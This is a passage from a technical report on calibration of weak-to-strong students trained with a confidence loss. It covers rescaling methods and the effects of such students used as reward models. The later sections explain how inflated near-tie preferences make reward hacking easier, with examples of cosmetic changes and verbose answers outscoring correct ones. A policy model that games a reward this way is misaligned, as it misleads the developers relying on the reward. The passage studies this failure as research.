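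van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measured calibration as well as accuracy. For each question, their model produced ten candidate responses, which they ranked by the average gap between the most likely and second most likely word in the answer. They then trained on these rankings with two standard algorithms, PPO and DPO. PPO first fits a separate reward model to the rankings, while DPO trains on them directly. Across six combinations of model and dataset, PPO lowered ECE in four and DPO raised it in five. The rankings came from the same procedure in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine what happens to calibration.

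Their two multiple-choice experiments show why the results can go either way:

| Training | Phi-2, CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | Gemma 2, ARC Easy: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 0.251 | 97.0% | 0.161 |
| PPO | 61.1% | 0.196 | 97.0% | 0.051 |
| DPO | 59.8% | 0.309 | 97.1% | 0.188 |

Gemma 2 was right on 97% of the questions, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its initial ECE of 16. The rest must have been underconfidence, even though van Niekerk and colleagues describe this model as well calibrated. Rewarding confidence was therefore a suitable correction, and PPO removed most of the error. DPO left the model underconfident, so its higher ECE here isn't evidence of overconfidence.

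Phi-2 was probably overconfident before training. If it was overconfident in every bin both before and after training, PPO raised its average confidence by about 1 point and its accuracy by almost 7, which lowered the ECE. Under the same assumption, DPO raised confidence by about 11 points and accuracy by 5, which increased the ECE. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that their method may reinforce errors that the model already makes confidently because it lacks the relevant facts.

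Two studies trained models to state a confidence that matches the share of their sampled answers that agree, and they got opposite results. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded the majority answer. ECE fell in all 24 combinations of three models and eight benchmarks, and accuracy rose in 23. For Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.8% and ECE fell from 0.753 to 0.120. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), training on agreement raised ECE to 0.432. Agreement itself had an ECE of 0.093 when used as the measure of confidence, so a fairly well-calibrated target doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated model.

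One difference is that Zhang and colleagues take their targets from a slowly updated record of earlier answers. They warn that without this record, rewarding the majority answer would make it more frequent, which would raise its confidence target, and the model could settle on one wrong answer with confidence near 1. The two studies don't establish whether the record explains their different results. In weak-to-strong training, the target combines the supervisor's fixed labels with the student's hardened predictions, which change as the student learns.

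Certainty rewards can also affect ranking quality. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on cybersecurity questions with Intuitor, raising its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 0.398 to 0.494. On one benchmark, they also scored errors among the model's most confident answers, with lower scores being better. Training reduced the score for the most confident 5% from 65.0 to 28.3. The trained model's score for the top 20% was lower still, at 24.9, so narrowing the selection to the top 5% didn't reduce the risk further. However, the top 5% contains only 25 answers, too few to put much weight on this difference.

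Training on correct labels doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on correct answers made language models more overconfident, even though their expected calibration error on mathematics was already above 0.3. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary rewards for correctness harm calibration, but that a reward targeting calibration improved it. A model that becomes overconfident after training on its own certainty might therefore have become overconfident with correct labels too.

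*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested three self-improvement methods for language models over several rounds and found that overconfidence grew as the rounds went on. The loss formula predicts the same pattern for EleutherAI's repeated relabelling.

### How far the results carry over to weak-to-strong training

The confidence loss differs from these methods in the labels it uses, in the weight of its self-training term, and probably in how well calibrated the model is before that term takes effect.

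| Setting | Outside label for the same example | Calibration without self-training | Weight of the model's own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | None for unlabelled images | Better than with it, on CIFAR-100 | The whole loss for those images |
| Entropy minimisation at test time | None | ECE of 0.053 on ImageNet-C | The whole loss |
| Language models rewarded for certainty | None | Often overconfident, sometimes underconfident | The whole reward |
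| Confidence loss | The supervisor's soft label | Unknown, possibly underconfident | α, usually 0.5 to 0.75 |

The supervisor's label is the main reason to expect a smaller effect in weak-to-strong training. The pseudo-labelling loss on an unlabelled image is lowest when the model is certain, whereas the supervisor's soft label keeps the optimum of the confidence loss below certainty. FixMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 was 89% of its error rate. For a student at the optimum of the confidence loss on the invented hard task, the ratio would be 69% at α = 0.75 and 38% at α = 0.5, which are still large calibration errors. The supervisor's labels also restrain confidence most where the two models disagree, even when the student is right.

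Whether the extra confidence does harm depends on whether the student would otherwise have been underconfident or overconfident. Gemma 2 shows that making an underconfident model more confident can improve its calibration, and a naive student may also be underconfident. If so, results from language models that started out badly overconfident are a poor guide to how extra confidence would affect it.

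The student's overconfidence depends on training time as well as on α, the weight of the self-training term. Tent's calibration error kept rising as the updates continued. Burns and colleagues trained only briefly, so their students may have stopped well before reaching the optimum. A developer who trains for longer with the same α could get a more overconfident student.

These results make it likely that a confidence loss raises the student's confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones, but they can't show whether the student ends up overconfident, which also depends on how much accuracy it gains. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 0.70, and a student trained on correct labels would reach 90%. With the median PGRs that Burns and colleagues report for their largest gap, about 25% and 80%, the naive student reaches 75% accuracy and the confident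 student 86%. If the naive student keeps its supervisor's confidence of 0.70, it is underconfident by 5 points. If the supervisor gives the confident student's answers an average probability of 0.66, that student's confidence at the optimum for α = 0.75 is 0.915, which makes it overconfident by 5.5 points. The two students could have almost the same ECE, with errors in opposite directions. If a student trained on correct labels would reach only 76%, the same PGR would give the confident student an accuracy of 74.8%, and the same confidence would be almost 17 points too high.

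## Restoring usable probabilities

A student that assigns a probability of 0.98 to answers it gets right 85% of the time may still be the best model a developer has. Correcting its probabilities usually takes fewer resources than retraining it, and the available methods depend mostly on whether the developer has trusted labels.

| Option | What it requires | Models in the supporting studies |
|---|---|---|
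| One rescaling of all confidences | A few hundred to a few thousand trusted labels | Image classifiers, chat models |
| Separate rescaling for agreements and disagreements | Trusted labels for both, and the supervisor's answer at the time of use | None |
| Projection onto a calibrated reference model | Unlabelled cases and a reference with reliable probabilities | Chat models paired with their own base versions |
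| A lower α, or an early end to the confidence term | A new training run, and trusted labels to choose the setting | Weak-to-strong students, for accuracy only |
| A separate source of probabilities | A second model or a probe, and usually trusted labels | Language models that reason before answering |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | Verified answers during training | Language models that reason before answering |

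None of the supporting studies measured calibration in a student trained with the confidence loss, so all six options are untested for that use. The arithmetic below is only a guide to what they should do.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number T:

c′ = σ(φ / T), with φ = log(c / (1 − c)),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 moves confidences towards one half, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The developer chooses the T that minimises the log loss on trusted labels,

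−Σ [r · log c′ + (1 − r) · log(1 − c′)],

where r is 1 if the student's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In the running example with α = 0.75, the student's confidence is 0.935 where it agrees with the supervisor and 0.855 where it disagrees. Dividing the corresponding log-odds, 2.67 and 1.77, by the best temperature, T of about 1.39, gives 1.92 and 1.28, or confidences of about 0.87 and 0.78. The accuracies are 0.867 and 0.80, so the ECE falls from 0.065 to about 0.008. The answers and the order of the confidences stay the same.

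Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it doesn't need many labels. In this example, the student's average corrected confidence has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points with a random sample of 200 trusted labels, and about 1.1 points with 1,000.

Temperature scaling works well on some language models. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a comparison for its own method. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fitting the temperature on 1,531 labelled questions lowered the ECE of three chat models from 0.127–0.253 to 0.036–0.045. But on CommonsenseQA, 9,741 labels lowered the ECE of one of the models, Ministral, only from 0.169 to 0.111. More labels wouldn't have helped much there, because either a single temperature couldn't describe the error or confidence was related to accuracy differently in the fitting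 and test questions.

That second possibility is a serious problem for weak-to-strong training, because people can most easily supply trusted labels for easy questions. Take the invented easy and hard tasks from earlier, at α = 0.75. On the easy task, the student's confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.94, and a T of 1.26 corrects the gap. On the hard task, the same T lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.85, but accuracy is 0.68, so the student is still overconfident by 17 points. A developer who can get trusted labels for even a hundred hard cases should use them to check a temperature fitted on easy ones.

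### More flexible fits

Platt scaling adds an intercept, so that c′ = σ(aφ + b). In the running example, a ≈ 0.55 and b ≈ 0.42 reproduce both accuracies exactly, but only because two parameters can always fit two points.

Platt scaling's extra parameter makes it less accurate on disagreements when labels are scarce. With 200 random labels, temperature scaling gets the confidence on disagreements wrong by about 3 points on average, including sampling error and 1.8 points of error that remain for any T near 1.39. Platt scaling does not have this remaining error, but it estimates the confidence on disagreements from only the 50 or so in the sample, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points. It becomes more accurate than temperature scaling on disagreements only above roughly 1,500 labels.

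The intercept matters more when the training data had the wrong share of positives. A developer can fit Platt scaling to the log-odds of "yes" instead of the log-odds of the confidence. If the student learned from balanced data but only 5% of real cases are positive, the right correction subtracts 2.94 from every log-odds value. This shift will rightly change many answers from "yes" to "no". Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever T is.

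Histogram binning sorts the confidences into bins and replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on the trusted labels. In a bin with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 2 with 400, so ten evenly filled bins need 1,000 to 4,000 labels for errors in that range. Bins with equal numbers of answers suit a confident student better than bins of equal width, as they do when measuring ECE.

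Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of confidence with the smallest squared error. The data determine where its steps fall, and a thousand labels is a reasonable minimum for it too. Its highest probabilities can be unreliable. If the 40 most confident answers in the sample are all right, it returns a probability of exactly 1 for them, although with an error rate of 7% this would still happen about one time in 20. Isotonic regression also can't correct a reversed order. If a student is wrong more often at 0.95 than at 0.85, isotonic regression gives both groups of answers the same probability, whereas binning can give the 0.95 group a lower one.

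Fitting one temperature to the answers where the student and supervisor agree, and another to those where they disagree, uses information that the student's confidence may not contain. In the earlier bin, the student has a confidence of 0.85 throughout but is right on 92% of the agreements and 64% of the disagreements. A shared temperature would leave this bin unchanged, because its average confidence is already correct. Fitted separately, the agreements get T = 0.71, which raises their confidence to 0.92, and the disagreements get T = 3.0, which lowers theirs to 0.64. With 200 trusted labels in each group, the standard errors of the two accuracy estimates are about 2 and 3.4 points. Unlike a shared temperature, separate temperatures can also improve the ranking of answers by confidence. The supervisor has to answer every question in use, but this usually takes little extra compute because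 it is the smaller model. I expect this to be the best use of a few hundred trusted labels for most weak-to-strong students, though no measurements support that yet.

### What rescaling can't separate

Suppose the student has 0.9 confidence in its answers to two equally common sets of questions, and is right on 95% of one and 55% of the other. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning all take the confidence as their only input, so each must return the same value for both sets. The best value is 0.75, which brings the ECE to zero but is 20 points too low for the first set and 20 points too high for the second.

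More labels don't help, because the limit isn't caused by sampling error. The rescaled student has a Brier score of 0.1875, while a model that gave 0.95 and 0.55 to the right sets would score 0.1475. The difference of 0.04 is the resolution that the student's confidence lacks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that real confidence signals can also differ in resolution when their ECE is nearly the same.

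A confidence loss can make a student's probabilities unreliable, because the confidence that minimizes the loss doesn't reflect how sure the student was. Temperature scaling reverses the general rise in confidence, but it can't recover the distinctions that the loss has removed. Recovering them requires another input, such as the supervisor's answer, the topic of the question, or a different model's probability.

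### Calibrating to the supervisor's labels

If a developer without trusted labels fits T on held-out labels from the supervisor, the log loss counts an answer as right whenever it matches the supervisor's. In the running example, the student's answers match the supervisor's on 75% of questions but are right on 85%.

How far the student's confidence falls depends on the method. Fitting only the temperature T by log loss gives a T of about 1.65 and an average confidence of 0.81. Any method that matches the average exactly lowers it to 0.75. Temperature scaling requires a T of about 2.2 to do this, which makes the student underconfident by about 10 points on agreements and 11 on disagreements. Binning is worse because, in this example, the student's confidence is always higher on agreements than on disagreements. The bins therefore return 1 for every agreement and 0 for every disagreement, which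 treats the student as wrong whenever it disagrees with the supervisor. Soft labels don't avoid the error. The supervisor gives the student's answers an average probability of 0.66, so a fit that matches those labels lowers the student's average confidence to 0.66.

Penso measured how much noisy labels harm calibration on medical images by replacing 20% of the calibration labels with random wrong ones. For one skin lesion classifier, temperature scaling on correct labels lowered the ECE from 0.017 to 0.006, but scaling on the noisy labels raised it to 0.165, almost ten times the ECE of the unscaled model.

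The thesis also gives a correction. If a share ε of labels is wrong at random and there are k classes, the true accuracy A in a bin follows from the measured rate of agreement Ã:

A = (Ã − ε/(k − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1)).

When the noise rate was known, the corrected method worked almost as well as using correct labels. It was less reliable with an estimated noise matrix. On chest X-rays with 5% noise, its ECE was 0.129, compared with 0.057 for ordinary temperature scaling on the same noisy labels.

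The derivation assumes that the wrong label and the model's prediction are independent given the true label. A student trained on its supervisor's labels breaks this assumption because it has learned some of the same mistakes. In the running example, the supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions, so ε = 0.3 and k = 2. Applied to the whole set, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.4, an accuracy of 112.5%. The two models would agree on only 64% of questions if their errors were independent. The extra agreement raises the formula's accuracy estimate, even though much of it comes from shared errors.

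### Calibration without trusted labels

Kong and colleagues propose a method that needs no correct labels but does need a second model with trustworthy probabilities. They call the strong, miscalibrated model the primary predictor and the weaker, calibrated one the reference. The method checks for contradictions between the two on unlabelled cases.

In their example, the primary predictor gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half. The reference always gives 50%. They can't both be calibrated, because the primary predictor's probabilities imply that the investment doubles in 40% of cases overall, while the reference's imply 50%. The method replaces the primary predictor's probabilities with the closest ones that are compatible with the reference, which are 20% and 80% under the Brier score. This improves the Brier score by exactly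 0.01 for any true rates in the two halves that average 50%.

The general theorem has the same form. If some assignment of outcomes would make both models calibrated, no fixed correction is guaranteed to help. Otherwise, as long as the reference is calibrated, the projection lowers the expected loss by at least its distance from the original predictions. This holds for the Brier score and, with some restrictions, for log loss. In practice, the method rounds confidences to the nearest 0.01, counts how often each pair of reports occurs, and solves a convex optimisation problem in a few seconds, after which the developer no longer needs the reference.

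Kong and colleagues tested it on chat models, using each model's base version (before instruction training) as the reference. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and benchmark | Reference | Chat model | Projection, no labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
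| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The projection cut ECE by 47% to 87% and left accuracy almost unchanged. It beat temperature scaling in three of the six cases, even though it uses no labels. The reference's ECE doesn't predict where the projection works, because even a perfectly calibrated reference can provide too little information to constrain another model. The Llama references were very well calibrated, yet the Llama chat models kept about half of their calibration error. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the Llama base model giving low confidence to unusually many questions.

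### Whether a weak supervisor can be the reference

Burns and colleagues found their weak labels typically well calibrated, so the supervisor seems a natural reference. The guarantee is much more demanding than that. Kong and colleagues extend it to imperfect references by subtracting a penalty for the reference's calibration error. For yes/no questions and the Brier score, their condition for a guaranteed improvement reduces to

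typical shift in probability > 2√e,

where the typical shift is the root-mean-square change the projection makes, and e is the reference's average calibration error. The small supervisors that Yao and colleagues trained had an ECE of about 0.042 at best. Taking that as e, the projection would have to move the student's probabilities by 41 points before the theorem promised anything. A guaranteed gain from a 10-point shift requires e below 0.0025. The bound is pessimistic, as the results for Ministral on CommonsenseQA show, but a developer can't cite it as assurance for an ordinary supervisor.

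Even a perfectly calibrated supervisor leaves a difficulty that is specific to overruling. Take the student's confidences from the running example, and to keep the sums short, let the supervisor give 0.70 to each of its answers. If the student were calibrated, the supervisor would be right on 93.5% of the agreements and 14.5% of the disagreements, or 73.75% overall. This contradicts its calibrated 70%. The student may be too confident where it agrees, or not confident enough where it disagrees, and nothing in the unlabelled data can settle which. The projection splits the difference:

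| Questions | Student's confidence | After projection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.935 | 0.90 | 0.867 |
| Disagreement | 0.855 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The total Brier score improves by 0.0014, as guaranteed. But the student's overconfidence on the disagreements grows from 5.5 points to more than 9, and those are the questions where a user most needs to know whether to believe the student.

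This method cannot detect some overconfidence. If a student is 5 points too confident on the agreements and 15 points too confident on the disagreements, its probabilities imply a supervisor accuracy of exactly 70%, so the projection does not change them.

DACA, another label-free method in the same experiments, fits a temperature by matching the reference's probabilities on the questions where both models give the same answer. It did better than the projection on Llama. In the running example, however, the supervisor's average confidence in the shared answers is 0.74, while 86.7% of them are right, because an answer is more likely to be right when both models give it. Matching 0.74 requires a temperature of about 2.5, which leaves the student underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.85.

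The student's own pretrained checkpoint might be a better reference than its supervisor, and this pairing is closer to what Kong and colleagues tested. The checkpoint must be able to attempt the task before fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues suggest checking a candidate reference on a small labelled set when nothing else supports the choice. A developer with such a set could also fit a temperature directly on it, and should at least compare the two methods.

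### A weaker or shorter confidence term

Lowering α lowers the confidence floor, but on hard tasks it removes the loss's main benefit. On the invented hard task, average confidence matches accuracy only at α = 0.20. At that setting, the loss favours the supervisor's answer whenever the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability below 0.375, so the student can overrule the supervisor only when the supervisor disagrees mildly. This is another reason to choose α for accuracy and rescale the probabilities afterwards.

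A developer could also set α to 0 for the last part of training. The targets then return to the supervisor's soft labels, and the student's confidence starts to fall. In the running example, it falls from 0.935 towards 0.74 on agreements and from 0.855 towards 0.42 on disagreements. It matches the true accuracy after 35% of that fall on agreements but after only 13% on disagreements, so no single stopping point suits both unless the percentage rises almost three times as fast on agreements. If confidence in the student's answer on a disagreement falls below 0.5, the answer changes, and if the fall continues to the end, the result is a naive student. The developer would need trusted labels to decide when to stop, and with those labels temperature scaling is safer because it can't change any answers.

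### A separate source of probabilities

A developer can take the answer from the confident student and the probability of that answer from a naive student trained on the same labels. The naive student's probabilities will probably be too low, so they still need rescaling on trusted labels. But its training didn't reward confidence, so it may have kept some of the distinctions between easy and hard questions that the confidence loss removed. Kong and colleagues describe a related method for chat models, BaseCal, in which the base model scores the chat model's answers.

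A probe takes less compute than a second student. It is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a probe with the confidence that reasoning models state after answering. In both model families, the probe had almost no calibration error and higher resolution, meaning it better separated right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidences were systematically too high. The probabilities of the models' output tokens also had most of their error at high confidence, which suggests that activations can hold information about correctness that the output doesn't show.

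The probe has to learn from trusted labels for the confident student's own answers. A probe trained on agreement with the weak supervisor would learn to predict that agreement, so even excellent calibration on held-out weak labels would not show that its probabilities match how often the student is correct. It is also unknown whether the confidence loss leaves useful information in the activations.

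### Losses and rewards that target calibration

Another strictly proper loss may give better probabilities than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhan and colleagues' generative cross-entropy divides the probability of the labelled class by the total probability the model gives that class across the batch. They report better accuracy and calibration than with ordinary cross-entropy on sets of 2,000 and 5,000 images. But when the labels come from a weak supervisor, the ideal solution is still to reproduce the supervisor's distribution.

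Students that generate text can learn to write down a confidence c after each answer. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, known as RLCR, is

r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be right and by stating their true probability. With the supervisor's labels in place of correct ones, p becomes the chance of agreement, and the same reward teaches the student to copy its supervisor and to report how often it succeeds.

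Training on verified answers doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and two other calibration rewards. During training, the Brier score improved and ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14 as the model learned a better average level of confidence. But it got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

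Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning explores confidence values. Before training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. The update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already produces it. A model that almost never outputs 0.3 therefore learns almost nothing about when 0.3 would get a higher reward, and it keeps choosing among the few high values it already uses. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

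Ranking quality doesn't always fall. On the final benchmarks in the same paper, four of the five calibration rewards gave a higher average AUC than the untrained model. RLCR raised it from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other tasks. Developers should therefore measure ranking as well as ECE after such training, rather than assume that ranking has worsened.

CalibSFT adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 50 responses, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between its own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of the 50 that are right. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The training set contains equal numbers of responses at each target value, and the model learns to state low confidence on wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning. Adding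 CalibSFT before RLCR lowered RLCR's ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUC from 0.82 to 0.86. Used alone, CalibSFT lowered the AUC on other tasks from 0.66 to 0.61.

Of the five rewards, ReDoubt best suits a confident student because it trains for correct answers first and then tunes only the stated confidence. A developer could similarly train the student's answers with the confidence loss and then train its stated confidence with trusted labels. But the gains in calibration may not extend to the questions that matter. RLCR's ECE was 0.145 on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, and 0.312 on other tasks. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that RLCR had a better ECE than the paper's own method on familiar kinds of question but lost that advantage on unfamiliar ones.

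## Using a confident student as a reward model

A reward model scores a chat model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. If a weak-to-strong student is the reward model, its probabilities determine how hard training pushes the chat model towards one answer and away from another. How much the student's overconfidence matters depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### From preference probabilities to scores

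A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer in each pair. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice for preference data. The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference:

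r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A preference of 0.55 corresponds to a score difference of 0.20, a preference of 0.80 to 1.39, and a preference of 0.99 to 4.60. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor supplies the preferences. The confidence loss treats each pair as a yes/no question about whether the first answer is better. If the supervisor gives the student's choice a preference of 0.60, the loss at α = 0.5 raises the target to 0.80, which raises the target score difference from 0.41 to 1.39.

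Ordinary reward models can also have inflated reward differences. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that training on hard labels harms calibration. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this training can also drive preference probabilities towards 1. The supervisor's soft labels avoid this problem, but the confidence loss partly reintroduces it, with weight α.

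Preference pairs also need a fixed threshold of one half. If the student gives A over B a probability of 0.52 and the batch threshold is 0.55, the hardened prediction favours B. If the same pair appears in the opposite order, the student gives B over A a probability of 0.48, and the hardened prediction favours A.

A reward model can't reach the optimum of the confidence loss on every pair, because the score difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose A over B, B over C and A over C all have a target probability of 0.80. If the first two pairs reach it, A over C ends up at 0.94. The total loss is lowest when the first two pairs are each at about 0.73 and A over C is at about 0.87.

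### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change which answer is kept. The method also limits the effect of a wrong score. An answer can be kept only if the model generates it, so choosing the best of 32 makes any particular answer at most 32 times as likely as before.

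In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that calibration matters little for this use. Their reward model reads the record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. They trained five versions on different proportions of successful and failed attempts, and had each version choose among 32 attempts by the same agent. ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but the share of issues solved ranged only from 69.4% to 71.8%. The best-performing version had an ECE of 0.299.

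Best-of-n sampling can still select worse answers if the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes over-optimisation, in which selecting or training for a learned reward first improves the true quality of the answers and then often reduces it, while the learned reward keeps rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

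### Reinforcement learning and the size of the scores

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. The developer trains the chat model, called the policy, to earn high rewards, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The policy that maximises this gives each answer y a probability proportional to

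starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β).

Compared with the starting policy, the odds of A against B are multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). In terms of the preference probability p, this multiplier is

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so multiplying all rewards by a constant k has the same effect as dividing β by k. In the running example, the student trained with α = 0.75 has an average confidence of 0.915 and an accuracy of 0.85. Their log-odds are 2.38 and 1.73, which differ by a factor of about 1.37. If the student multiplied every score difference by that factor, a β of 0.1 would act like a β of 0.073, and raising β to 0.137 would cancel the error. Developers usually try several values of β, so they may correct uniform overconfidence without noticing it. Temperature scaling makes the same correction by dividing the scores by the same factor.

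Some algorithms cancel out a uniform scaling of the rewards. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the normalized rewards stay the same.

### Near-ties

But the confidence loss doesn't stretch all differences equally. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, the supervisor gives A 0.60, and the student, at the optimum for α = 0.5, gives A 0.80. At β = 0.1, the correct reward would multiply the policy's odds of choosing A over B by (0.55 / 0.45)^10, or about 7. The student's reward would multiply them by 4^10, or about one million. If the starting policy chose A over B once in 1,000 times, the correct reward would raise this to about 0.7%, while the student's reward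 would raise it to 99.9%. A real training run may stop well before this point, but it moves in that direction.

A larger β can't fix this without weakening preferences that should be strong. Restoring the near-tie's multiplier to 7 requires a β of about 0.69. Suppose another pair has a true preference of 0.80, and the supervisor also gives it 0.80 but the student gives it 0.90. The correct multiplier for this pair at β = 0.1 is about one million, but the student's reward at β = 0.69 gives only 24. No single β corrects both pairs, because the student's score difference must be divided by 6.9 for the near-tie but only by 1.6 for the clearer pair.

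Inflated near-ties also make reward hacking easier, where the policy finds answers that score well without being better. Suppose a correct answer beats a wrong one with probability 0.80, while a cosmetic change, such as bold headings or extra length, wins with probability 0.55. If these effects are additive, correctness adds 1.39 to the reward and each cosmetic change adds 0.20, so a wrong answer needs seven such changes to outscore a correct one. After the same hardening as above, correctness adds 2.20 and each change adds 1.39, so two are enough. This changes the ranking of answers, so it also affects best-of-n sampling.

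Reinforcement learning searches for such errors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average over the preference data while the policy concentrates on answers that the model scores much too high. Errors that are rare in the test set can then be common in the trained policy's output.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with GRPO. A prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8.0, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20.0. The mean of the group of four is 9.0, so after standardisation the good answer gets −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Training therefore makes the good answer less likely. If the bad answer had scored below 16, the good answer would have been above the mean, even with the two still in the wrong order. The size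 of the error therefore matters here as well as the order.

The developer can limit the damage by bounding the reward, using the probability that an answer beats a fixed reference answer instead of the log-odds. If the reference answer's reward is 0.50, the near-tie's reward is 0.30 higher, when it should be only 0.05 higher. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is then about 20 instead of the correct 1.6, which is still wrong but far below one million.

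*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested a bounded reward of this kind, called PAR. With the unbounded reward, training of Llama3.1-8B showed reward hacking after 1,600 steps and collapsed after 2,500, while training with PAR stayed steady. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference, which the paper tentatively attributes to that model's earlier training in reasoning. The paper also found that win rates judged by another language model rose with preference scores at first, but the relationship weakened above a score of about 0.8. At the optimum for α = 0.75, a student gives at least 0.80 to any answer it prefers, unless the supervisor gives that answer less than 0.20. High scores from such a student would therefore include many weak preferences.

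### Combining rewards

Averaging the scores of several reward models gives more weight to the overconfident ones. Suppose a calibrated model prefers A with a probability of 0.70, and a second model prefers B with a probability of 0.90 when the correct probability is 0.60. Averaging their score differences gives B a probability of 0.66. If the second model had given B 0.60, the average would have favoured A with a probability of 0.55. The developer can rescale each model's scores before averaging or use trusted scores to choose the weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) takes the second approach, tuning the weights on a small number of samples scored by a trusted reward.

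Averaging the scores of several confident students can recover near-ties that each student turns into a clear preference, but only if their choices are independent. If each student assigns probability 0.80 to its own choice and 55% of them choose A, the average score difference is 0.14, close to the correct 0.20. Students that share a supervisor and a pretrained model will probably choose the same side much more often than in this example.

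Shared errors also weaken methods that measure uncertainty by how much reward models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that lowering rewards where the variance is high helps only if the variance reflects real uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) turns upper and lower bounds on each score into a range for the preference probability. If the score difference is 0.20 and could be off by 1 in either direction, the range is 0.31 to 0.77, so either answer may be better. If hardening raises the difference to 1.39 and the margin stays the same, the range becomes 0.60 to 0.92, and the near-tie looks like a clear preference.

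A confident student's scores can also outweigh other rewards. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 1 for passing a factual check, and compares a correct answer with a slightly better written one that fails the check. The correct answer wins if a naive student scores the better written one 0.41 higher, but loses if a confident student scores it 1.39 higher. Raising β doesn't help, because it divides both rewards by the same amount, so the developer has to rescale the student's scores separately.

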